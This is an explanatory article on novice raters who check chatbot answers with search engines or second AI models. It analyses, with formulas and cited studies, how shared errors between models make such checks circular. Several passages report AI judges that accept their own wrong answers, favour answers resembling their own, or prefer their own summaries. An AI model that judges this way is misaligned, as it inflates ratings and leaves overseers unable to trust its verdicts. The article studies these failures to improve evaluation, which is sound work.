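# Novice raters who check AI answers with search engines and other AI models

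## How novices rate AI answers, and when a check is circular

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, known as raters, to judge one or more chatbot answers to a question for accuracy, helpfulness or style. Many raters judge answers on subjects they have never studied, and use a search engine or another AI model to check what they cannot judge themselves. Researchers disagree about how far these tools can replace knowledge of the subject.

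A rater with no medical training might have to judge whether a chatbot's answer about the dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, is accurate. The rater might find a web page that gives the same dose, get the same dose from a second chatbot, and mark the answer accurate because all three sources agree. Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported that Google's contract raters assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise, and that their instructions included an example about evidence for the right dosage of lisinopril. Under the instructions, raters could check for misleading content using "current knowledge or quick web search", and they did not need to do a "rigorous fact check" when they judged helpfulness. Some tasks had a three-minute deadline. Google replied that some of the workers who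 worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead.

Whether the search and the second chatbot taught the rater anything depends on where each of them got the number.

### What companies do with ratings

The best-known use of these ratings is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect many judgments that one answer is better than another, train a separate model to predict those judgments, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get high predicted scores. The method depends on people judging accurately. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-AI Complementarity* that when people can't, training may reward answers that only look good. So a rater who approves a wrong dose does more harm than missing one error, because the approved answer is then used as an example of a good one.

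This work continues on a large scale. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what they think the user wants, and rate and critique a set of replies. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

Companies also use ratings to measure their systems. The longest-running case is web search, where about 16,000 contract workers rate results for Google. According to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026), no single rating changes where a page appears, but Google combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 100, and in 2023 it ran 124,942 experiments in which raters compared results with and without a proposed change. One careless rating barely affects an average that large, but a mistake still affects it when hundreds of raters make it because they all found the same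 faulty page.

The remaining use is testing automatic judges, which are AI models that rate answers far faster than people can. Developers decide whether to trust such a judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that this comparison can mislead even when the human verdicts are sound. They cite a study in which automatic scores ranked whole systems exactly as people did, but agreement on individual items ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the metric. They also describe a "rubber-stamp effect", in which people approve an AI model's labels without examining them critically. If that happens, the supposedly human verdicts are partly AI output, and a high score for the automatic judge mostly shows that two models agree.

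### Why the work reaches people outside their field

Chatbot users ask about everything, and it would be expensive to find a pharmacist to rate every answer about medication. For a time Google let its raters skip questions they could not judge. In December 2024 it reversed the rule for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm that rates answers from Google's Gemini models. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that raters were now told to rate the parts of the prompt they understood and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the area. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the task to someone better qualified. Google answered that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content. That is a fair point about style and format, but someone who knows no pharmacology can tell whether an answer about lisinopril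 is clearly laid out and still have trouble rating its accuracy.

Time limits make this worse. Some of Google's raters told reporters that they guessed which of two chatbot answers was better because they didn't have time to research unfamiliar technical topics. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* gives the limits as 60 seconds to several minutes. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, 87% of whom said they regularly get tasks they aren't adequately trained for. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and the sample is small, so the figure is better evidence that the complaint is common than of its exact rate across the industry.

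Nobody outside the companies knows how many people do this work. An organiser quoted by The Nation (2025) estimated that Google alone may rely on as many as 12,000 AI contract workers. Some are skilled. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals who have lost their jobs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. A laid-off lawyer may be an excellent judge of an answer about state law but unable to judge the next one, about blood pressure.

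### What "as good as an expert" can mean

A novice rater is anyone who judges AI answers in a field they have no training in, whatever they know about other fields. The rated model is the model that wrote the answers. A checking model is an AI model that judges those answers, whether a rater consults it or developers use it without a rater.

To score raters, researchers need a verdict to treat as correct, called the reference label, which usually comes from other people. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had three people judge each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers and used the majority verdict as the label. Those three had trained in fact-checking, which is different from training in medicine or law. The researchers reviewed some of the labels and found them very accurate, but such a label is still a careful human opinion. If the people who set the label read the same web pages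 as a novice using a search engine, a verdict based on a mistake in those pages will count as correct.

Specialists who work alone do not always match the reference label either. The share of their verdicts that match is called expert accuracy, so "as good as an expert" can also mean having the same accuracy as these specialists. Suppose pharmacists judge a chatbot's answers to 100 questions about drugs and match the reference label on 85. If a novice also matches on 85, a report could accurately say that the novice equalled the experts or that the novice was wrong 15 times.

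A rater who accepts all 100 answers without reading them scores 90 and beats the pharmacists, but catches none of the ten errors. A single accuracy figure is therefore not much use. It has to be split into the share of right answers that the rater accepts and the share of wrong answers that the rater rejects, which for this rater are 100% and 0%.

### How a check can return the rated model's own claim

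A check is circular when the source used for it got the claim from the rated model, or from the same place the model did. In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein compares checking a memory only against another memory to buying several copies of the morning paper to confirm its contents. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* connects this passage with the need to appeal to something independent. A rater's check can become circular in four ways, and only the first is easy to notice.

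The plainest circular check is to ask the same model again. Opening a new conversation, so that the model has no record of its earlier answer, helps less than one might hope. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had six AI models answer questions about medical images and then, in a fresh session, judge whether the answers were correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. The researchers also gave each model the others' wrong answers, without revealing where any answer came from. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how easily each model's errors were accepted, they found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had produced that answer itself. When the researchers hid the answer and asked the question again, the models made the same error or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. These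 were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and judging a scan is harder to reduce to a simple check than looking up a dose. The percentages may not carry over to questions about lisinopril, but models could still tend to repeat and accept their own errors there.

A rater may also do this without knowing it. Alba's contractors did not know which system had written the answers they were rating. One of them, working on a task for Google, saw an answer that opened with a phrase associated with OpenAI's GPT-4. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) notes that in automatic scoring, too, a model can end up grading its own text through incidental exposure.

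Asking a different company's model is somewhat safer than asking the same model again, but developers train large models on overlapping text, so the second model may have learned the same mistake from the same place. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts and had AI models look for them. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. The second model evidently helped, but Song could not tell whether this was because it was different or because it was more capable, since two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research* (2026) sensibly argues that a second model can show that a claim is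 doubtful, but that someone has to consult a reliable outside source to establish which version is true.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) goes further and argues that using one model's output to justify another's is circular by construction, however good the models become. That seems too strong if it means the second opinion carries no information, because Song's reviewers did find real errors. It is more convincing as a claim about what a rater may conclude when two models agree. How much their agreement proves depends on how likely they are to make the same error.

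The outside source can also be AI text. A rater who searches for the dose may land on a health page written by a model, possibly the same one they are rating. According to Rijo, Google's manual for search raters has since January 2025 allowed the lowest grade for pages whose main content comes from automated tools and adds little value. This rule suggests that such pages appear in search results, but it doesn't show how often. A rater may be unable to tell that a model wrote a page with a stock photograph of a doctor, whereas a person who asks a second chatbot knows that a machine is answering.

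A rater may also search Google without opening a web page. Google now places an AI Overview, a summary written by its own models, above many search results. Someone who checks Gemini's answers on Google may therefore read the output of a closely related model and believe they have searched the web. The summary includes links, and a rater who opens them and reads the original pages can still find independent evidence, but a rater with only three minutes may not do so.

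In an older kind of failure, the chatbot and the page used to check it both repeat an earlier human error. Suppose a handbook misprinted the dose of lisinopril years ago, a health website copied the figure, and the chatbot later learned it from one or the other. A rater who finds the website is not reading the model's own claim, but the two sources are still not independent, because both got the figure from the same misprint. Restricting the search to pages from before chatbots existed would exclude AI-written text but could still return this page, which may be much older than the chatbot.

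Tracing where each source got its figure would help. *AutoVerifier* (2026), a proposed system for checking claims automatically, attempts this for research literature. It rates each source's independence as high, medium or low, based on shared authors and institutions and closeness in the citation network. It also looks up cited works to see whether they support the claims they are cited for. A figure is much harder to trace from a website that copied it without attribution than from a research paper, which names its authors and references.

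### Lift or recycling

There are good reasons to expect search engines and AI assistants to lift novices to the level of experts. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A novice could not work out a dose of lisinopril, but can easily find the manufacturer's prescribing information with a search engine and compare the dose in the answer with the one listed there. On such a question, the novice mostly lacks a fact that the pharmacist knows, and these tools supply it. Jain and colleagues add that people and AI models have different strengths and weaknesses, so a rater with an AI assistant should in principle be able to do better than either alone. Even when the assistant reaches the wrong verdict, it may have found the web page that shows why the verdict is wrong.

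The opposite expectation is that tools will repeat the rated model's errors and so appear to confirm them. Dietz and colleagues show how large this effect can be in fully automatic grading. Some search systems used an automatic judge to order their results, and when the same judge then graded them, twelve scored above 0.95. People gave those twelve scores between 0.68 and 0.72. A novice who relies on a checking model could bring the same inflation into human ratings, and would struggle to notice it, since recognising a wrong dose on sight takes training that the novice lacks. Some companies evidently do not want raters to use AI at all. OpenAI has removed contractors for using it to review answers, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… slop to it*.

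The two expectations are hard to tell apart on answers the rated model got right, because an independent source and one that repeats the model's claims would both confirm them. They differ on the answers it got wrong. Raters who use tools should reject more of these than unaided raters if the tools help novices, but the same number or fewer if the tools repeat the same errors, even while the raters' overall accuracy rises.

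## How much a second opinion proves when errors are shared

When a checking model accepts an answer, a rater has reason to trust the answer more only if the checker accepts the rated model's right answers more often than its wrong ones. The rater can calculate how much more with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Suppose the rated model answers 100 questions about drugs and gets 80 right. A checking model accepts 90% of the right answers, or 72 of them. If it also accepts 20% of the wrong answers, or four of the 20, then 72 of the 76 answers it accepts are right. Its acceptance raises the probability that an answer is right from 80% to about 95%. If it accepts half of the wrong answers, the figure is about 88%. If it accepts 90% of them, the figure stays at 80%, so the rater learns nothing from the check.

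In general, let r be the share of the rated model's answers that are right, a the share of those right answers that the checker accepts, and b the share of the wrong answers that it accepts. Then:

P(right, given acceptance) = ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

If the checker accepts wrong answers as often as right ones, a equals b, and the probability that an accepted answer is right stays at r, its value before the check. The effect of other values is easier to calculate in odds. The odds that an answer is right start at 4 to 1, and acceptance multiplies them by a/b. When the checker accepts 90% of right answers, a/b is 4.5 if it also accepts 20% of wrong answers, 1.8 if it accepts 50% of them, and 1 if it accepts 90%.

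| Wrong answers the checker accepts | Accepted answers that are right | Rejected answers that are wrong | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72 of 76 (95%) | 16 of 24 (67%) | 88 |
| 50% | 72 of 82 (88%) | 10 of 18 (56%) | 82 |
| 90% | 72 of 90 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 74 |

A checker can give 74 correct verdicts out of 100 even when an answer it rejects is exactly as likely to be wrong as an answer picked at random.

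*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls the rise in the share of right answers "verifier gain". In the example, this gain is about 15, 8 and 0 percentage points. The paper found that, across nine sets of problems, the gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and shrank as the two models' answers became more alike.

The share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, b, has to be measured on the rated model's own errors. A checker might reject nearly every false statement in a general test and still accept most of what a similar model gets wrong. In the medical-image tests by Jin and colleagues, models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. If such a model accepted 90% of the right ones, its approval would raise the probability that an answer is right from 80% to only about 84%.

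### Why a checker with shared errors can still help

In the philosophy paper *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice should believe the expert who has more supporters, and imagines a guru whose followers repeat whatever the guru believes. A follower's agreement adds no evidence to the guru's word. Using the same ratio as above, Goldman shows that this also holds for someone who follows the guru only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as whether they follow doesn't depend on whether the belief is true. So an occasional disagreement doesn't prove that a checker judges answers independently. For example, the checker in the bottom row of the table rejects ten answers in 100, but in effect it picks them at random.

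In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that opinions which aren't independent can sometimes count, and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. They disagree about what a novice may conclude in general from learning that two people agree. The rater's case doesn't depend on settling that dispute. If the checker is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one, its acceptance can't change the odds that the answer is right.

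A checker that shares some of the rated model's errors can still be useful. Goldman requires only that the second opinion be partly independent, meaning that the checker is somewhat more likely to accept a claim when it is true than when it is false. A checker can meet this condition by taking a separate route, such as opening the manufacturer's prescribing information, or by reading the first model's reasons and looking for faults in them. In the middle row of the table, the checker misses half of the errors, but its acceptance still raises the chance that an answer is right from 80% to 88%. Its rejection raises the chance that an answer is wrong from 20% to 56%, so a rater with three minutes can spend them on the rejected answers. The checker also rejects eight right answers.

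Models may also share fewer errors than feared. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats every time it answers a question. When Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. These models are fairly old, and newer ones may share more errors. The gain also depends on the rater giving the checker's verdict its proper weight, because a rater who simply defers to it will treat an 88% probability as certainty.

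### When three checkers agree

Suppose 80% of an AI's answers are right, and a rater consults three checkers that each accept 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the checkers' errors are independent, each acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 4.5, so three acceptances raise the odds from 4 to 1 to about 365 to 1, a probability of 99.7%. If the three always answer alike, the second and third acceptances add nothing, and the probability is only about 95%. Among 10,000 answers, of which 2,000 are wrong, three independent checkers would all accept 16 wrong answers, while three identical ones would accept 400.

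A fairly small proportion of shared errors removes most of the benefit of extra checkers. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 wrong answers repeat a misconception that every checker shares. If the checkers err independently on the rest, and each still accepts 20% of wrong answers overall, all three would accept about 202 wrong answers, and an answer they all approved would have a 96.6% chance of being correct. A fourth checker with the same misconception would also accept those 200.

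Asking one model the same question several times is almost like consulting identical checkers. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, answered hard multiple-choice science questions 50 times each. In 77% of the results, it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

### The jury theorem's independent votes

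The idea that many agreeing judges can hardly be wrong draws support from the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, that each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and that their votes are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the number of voters grows.

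If three voters are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. When p is 80%, that comes to 89.6%. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on AI trading signals, proves that in one common model of correlated voters, the majority's accuracy falls steadily as the correlation between their errors rises. At a correlation of 1, the majority is right with probability p, the same as a single voter.

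Votes may not be independent even if the voters never influence each other, as *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, and a convincing liar will mislead many of them. Likewise, two AI models' answers are not independent if both models learned a dose from the same misprinted handbook, even if neither has seen the other's output. *Independent opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes four senses in which opinions can be independent, and which of them applies depends partly on the evidence people share.

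Separating the questions with the misprint from those without it makes the theorem's independence assumption more plausible, because within each group the shared source no longer explains why one checker errs and another doesn't. But on the misprinted questions each checker is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding checkers makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each is right 30% of the time, a majority of three is right about 22% of the time, and a majority of nine only about 10%. The encyclopedia entry calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, because the conditions that make one assumption plausible tend to undermine the other.

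Kohli (2026) tested nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. So anyone who wants to base a safety claim on the jury theorem has to measure how correlated the voters' errors are, as *Bridging Dependence* (2026) points out.

### How often two models accept the same false claim

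For two models, that measurement takes a set of claims known to be false. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term false agreement for the event that both models accept the same false claim. Its rate is:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

FA is the share of false claims that both models accept, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares that the first and second models accept. The correlation between their errors is ρ (rho). It is zero when an error by one model doesn't change the chance of an error by the other, and positive when they tend to err on the same claims.

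The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Each model scores 1 for a false claim it accepts and 0 for one it rejects. Independent models would both score 1 on a share p₁p₂ of the claims, so the excess overlap, or covariance, is FA − p₁p₂. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives ρ, and solving for FA gives the formula.

The overlap, meaning the share of false claims that both models accept, can't be larger than the smaller of their two error rates, min(p₁, p₂), because the more accurate model accepts every claim in it. The overlap also has a lower limit when the error rates add up to more than 100%. If one model accepts 70% of false claims and the other accepts 60%, the overlap is at least 30%.

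Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both models accept 0.5% of false claims. If the first model also accepts every false claim the second accepts, that share is 5%, ten times as high, although each model is as accurate as before. The correlation between their errors is then about 0.69, the highest possible here, since two models with different error rates can't err on exactly the same claims. A correlation of 0.3 is enough to raise the share both accept to about 2.5%.

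This also shows where b comes from in the Bayes example. If the rated model is the one with the 10% error rate, and the false claims it accepts are the ones it would make, the checker accepts a share FA/p₁ of those claims. With independent errors that share is 5%, the same as for false claims in general, but with full overlap it is 50%. A checker that rejects 95% of false claims in a test may therefore miss half of the rated model's errors. In the example with 80 right answers, an answer it approves would then have an 88% chance of being right, rather than the 98.6% implied by its test score.

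Gorbett and colleagues tested how many of one model's mistakes a second model can expose, using simple classifiers to infer each model's verdict from its internal activity. On average, disagreement between two models exposed only about two-fifths of the more accurate model's mistakes. Both models judged claims from existing datasets, and the researchers note that errors may overlap more when one model judges text that another has written.

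### Why the less correlated checker can be the worse choice

Choosing the checker whose errors are least correlated with the rated model's can backfire if that checker is less accurate, because ρ affects only the second term of the formula, while a higher error rate raises the first. Suppose again that the rated model has an error rate of 10%. If the checker has an error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.3, both accept 2.5% of false claims. With a checker that has an error rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.1, that figure rises to 3.2%. The less accurate checker would need a correlation below about 0.04 to do better.

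Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that a group of AI judges with more correlated errors can still be more accurate. They asked judges which of two answers was better, and compared the majority verdict of three leading models with that of a mixed group of eleven, which included five much weaker ones. The average error correlation was 0.56 for the leading models and 0.19 for the mixed group. A common summary is the effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number and ρ the average correlation. This was 1.4 for the leading models and 3.8 for the mixed group, yet the leading models were right on 93.3% of the 400 pairs and the mixed group on 91.5%. On a second dataset, where the leading models had a much smaller advantage in accuracy, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language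 Models Help?*, found that between groups of equal quality, the less correlated one does better, but the two chatbots a rater is choosing between are seldom equally good.

With three or more checkers, knowing exactly how often each pair errs together is not enough to work out how often all of them do. Suppose three checkers each accept half of all false claims, and no pair shows any correlation. If all three are independent, they jointly accept 12.5% of false claims. If the third instead accepts a false claim exactly when the first two give the same verdict, every pair is still uncorrelated, but all three now accept 25%. If the third accepts exactly when the first two differ, the three never all accept the same false claim. Chen therefore recommends measuring directly how often every model is wrong on the same question. No method of choosing among the models' answers, including voting, can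 be right on those questions.

### Asking about a claim and its opposite

All of these figures depend on knowing which claims are false, and a novice rater usually doesn't know that. One way to find some shared errors without reference labels is to look for answers that can't all be correct, as Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) did in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup can't sensibly give it less than a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one.

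Gorbett and colleagues extend this to two models. They ask each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. Exactly one of these is true, so if both models accept both statements, both have accepted a false one. A rater can tell this without knowing any arithmetic. A novice could do the same with "this dose is above the recommended maximum" and "this dose is not above the recommended maximum". The method works only if the two statements can't both be true.

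The share of pairs on which both models accept both statements is a lower bound on the rate of false agreement. Suppose the models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false statement in ten. In six of the ten, both also accept the true statement, so the check shows a false-agreement rate of at least 6%. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, which the researchers call a flip. The check can't count these four as shared errors.

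When both models answer a claim and its opposite wrongly, their answers are consistent and look the same as two correct verdicts. If both learned the misprinted maximum dose, both will say that a dangerous dose is within the limit and deny that it is above it. The check is therefore good at catching models that say yes to almost anything but poor at catching a mistake that both have learned thoroughly. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the check detected between 30% and 78% of the false agreement in their yes-or-no answers, depending on the dataset.

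Better models may make shared errors harder to detect. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer of the errors that change from one attempt to the next, but about as many, or slightly more, of the errors they repeat every time. Fluri and colleagues also warn that, with their own method, "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs". A cleverer analysis of the same verdicts can't identify the pairs that both models got wrong, because the same answers would be right if the true and false statements in those pairs were swapped.

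## How often AI models make the same mistakes

With an answer key, researchers can count shared errors directly by giving many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this with multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. The leaderboard from the model-sharing site Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

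When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random picks among them would have matched a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

The 60% applies only to questions that both models get wrong. The second model often gets the first model's missed questions right, so it would repeat fewer than 60% of the first model's errors. Suppose the rated model gets 30 of 100 drug questions wrong, and a second model gets 15 of those 30 wrong too. If 60% of those 15 answers match, the second model repeats nine of the 30 errors. A rater who put the same questions to the second model and accepted every answer that both models gave would miss those nine errors.

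Wrong answers matched more often when the two models came from the same company, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture, the underlying design of the network, added about 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture, and on Helm accuracy had a larger effect than company. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A rater therefore can't tell from the names of two chatbots how independent their answers are.

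Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the link with accuracy. If the key is wrong on a question, two good models will both give the right answer, and the comparison will count this as a shared error. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their apparent mistakes.

### Better models, more similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity differently. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that independent models with the same accuracies would reach:

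similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, and a third of those wrong answers would match by chance, so they would agree on about 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity score is about 0.28, where 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models still count as similar if their top answers differ but their probabilities are close.

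Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models were more similar to each other on both sets of test questions. Models were only slightly more similar on the hardest questions than on the rest, so difficulty probably isn't the main cause of the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which are the kind raters consult.

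The researchers then had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of answers from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. If the small model's written answers were also 41% right, the judge must have accepted at least half of its wrong ones. The study shows a correlation, and the researchers note that proving a cause would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

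Kim and colleagues tested models as judges by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong. A rater who checks a strong chatbot with a weaker one may therefore reject correct answers as well as accept incorrect ones.

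### Checking with another company's model

A rater might try to avoid shared errors by using a model from a different family, such as checking an answer from Meta's Llama with Google's Gemma. Gorbett and colleagues, whose formula for false agreement appeared above, tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families. The models had between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the study covered 498 combinations of model pair and dataset.

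For this comparison, Gorbett and colleagues again inferred verdicts from the models' internal activity, using two kinds of classifier. A mass-mean classifier uses the difference between a model's average activity on true claims and on false ones, and a logistic classifier statistically fits a boundary between the two.

| Classifier | Pairing | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
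| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families reliably lowered the correlation between their errors but hardly changed false agreement, the share of false claims that both models missed. With logistic classifiers, false agreement rose slightly. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, and the models' separate error rates account for the rest, so a fall in correlation of this size removes about one percentage point. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. Two families each contained only one model, which was relatively inaccurate and could appear only in mixed pairs. When the researchers excluded these two models, mixing families still lowered false agreement by only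 about one point with one classifier and not at all with the other.

Raters see what a model writes, not its internal activity. When the models answered yes or no, two models both accepted 30.2% of false claims, partly because many models said yes too readily. To correct for this, the researchers adjusted each model's threshold for answering yes until it said yes as often as its mass-mean classifier. The share of false claims that both accepted then fell to 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the classifiers.

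The study also used yes-or-no answers with adjusted thresholds to measure how often a statement was false when two models both accepted it. It took the paired true and false statements described earlier and counted only the pairs in which both models accepted the same statement. For a typical pair of models, that statement was false in 8% to 37% of cases on three datasets, which tested whether one passage implies another, whether a passage supports a yes or a no, and whether a film review is positive. On simple facts, such as which country a city is in, the share was below 3%. Guessing would give a share of at least 50%, so 37% is better than guessing but still a poor result, on a hard task.

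These models answered without step-by-step reasoning, and a chatbot that reasons before it answers may do better. They also judged fixed claims, and their errors could overlap more if they judged each other's answers.

Other comparisons differ on how much a change of family helps. In Kohli's tests, judges from the same family had an error correlation only about 0.05 higher than judges from different families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, had a correlation of 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check labels for online shopping, found a larger gap, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. A model from a different family seems to be a reasonable first choice, but the difference in family does little to predict how a particular pair will perform.

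### Nine judges with two votes' worth of information

Kohli's nine judges were AI models from seven families, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They judged how two sentences were related, for example whether the second followed from the first or contradicted it, on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. The reference label was the majority verdict of 100 people. On the first dataset, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. On the other two datasets, they were worth 2.4 and 2.5. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the first dataset, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

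Some of these errors may be differences of interpretation. People often disagree about such sentences, and when all nine models were wrong, about half of the errors came from answering "contradiction" too readily. The models may use the word more loosely than the crowd did. But this can't fully explain the errors, because the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and to about 2.0 on a separate test of choosing the better of two answers.

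The best single judge roughly matched the majority vote on one of the three datasets and beat it on the others, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models answering legal questions. Their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time and the best model 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. In *SynthAVE*, by contrast, the combined verdict of 21 judges beat every individual judge, even though the 21 were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

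Combining highly correlated judges can still work better than using the best one alone, provided the others aren't too much weaker. A novice also has a practical reason to consult several models, because finding out which one is best requires an answer key.

### Judges of a different design

A model that works differently might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. These models score an answer against a list of criteria and return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. The researchers compared them with three ordinary language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on 5,003 judgments that people had also made.

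They then picked out 84 of Jev's most confident errors, 12 from each of seven sets of graded ratings. Of the three language models' 252 verdicts on these items, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, the expected rate would have been 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave the same wrong verdict on comparable items. For the Decider, the corresponding figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. With each company's more expensive model, the observed rates were 94.8% for Jev and 79.8% for the Decider.

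The 96% applies only to the errors Jev was most confident about. Across all of Jev's errors, the language models repeated its answer 9 to 34 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than they would have if their errors were independent of Jev's. Even so, a system that sent Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. The gain was small because there were few cases where the language model was right and Jev was wrong.

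"Wrong" here means different from the human rating, and the ratings were sometimes doubtful. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on datasets with several human raters, 62 were on items where those raters disagreed with each other. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. For example, Jev and the language models all gave learners' essays lower marks than people did and almost never used the top levels. If the models applied the criteria literally while people marked more generously, Jev and the language models would appear to share an error without having misunderstood what they were given. This explanation doesn't fit the Decider, which matched the human marks on the essays about as often as the raters matched each other.

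### Models that grade their own answers

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models preferred their own summaries of news articles, and that this self-preference was linked to how well the models recognised their own writing. Self-preference matters to raters who check an answer with the same chatbot that wrote it. But researchers couldn't always tell bias from good judgment in the early experiments, because a model that writes better summaries than its rival should prefer its own.

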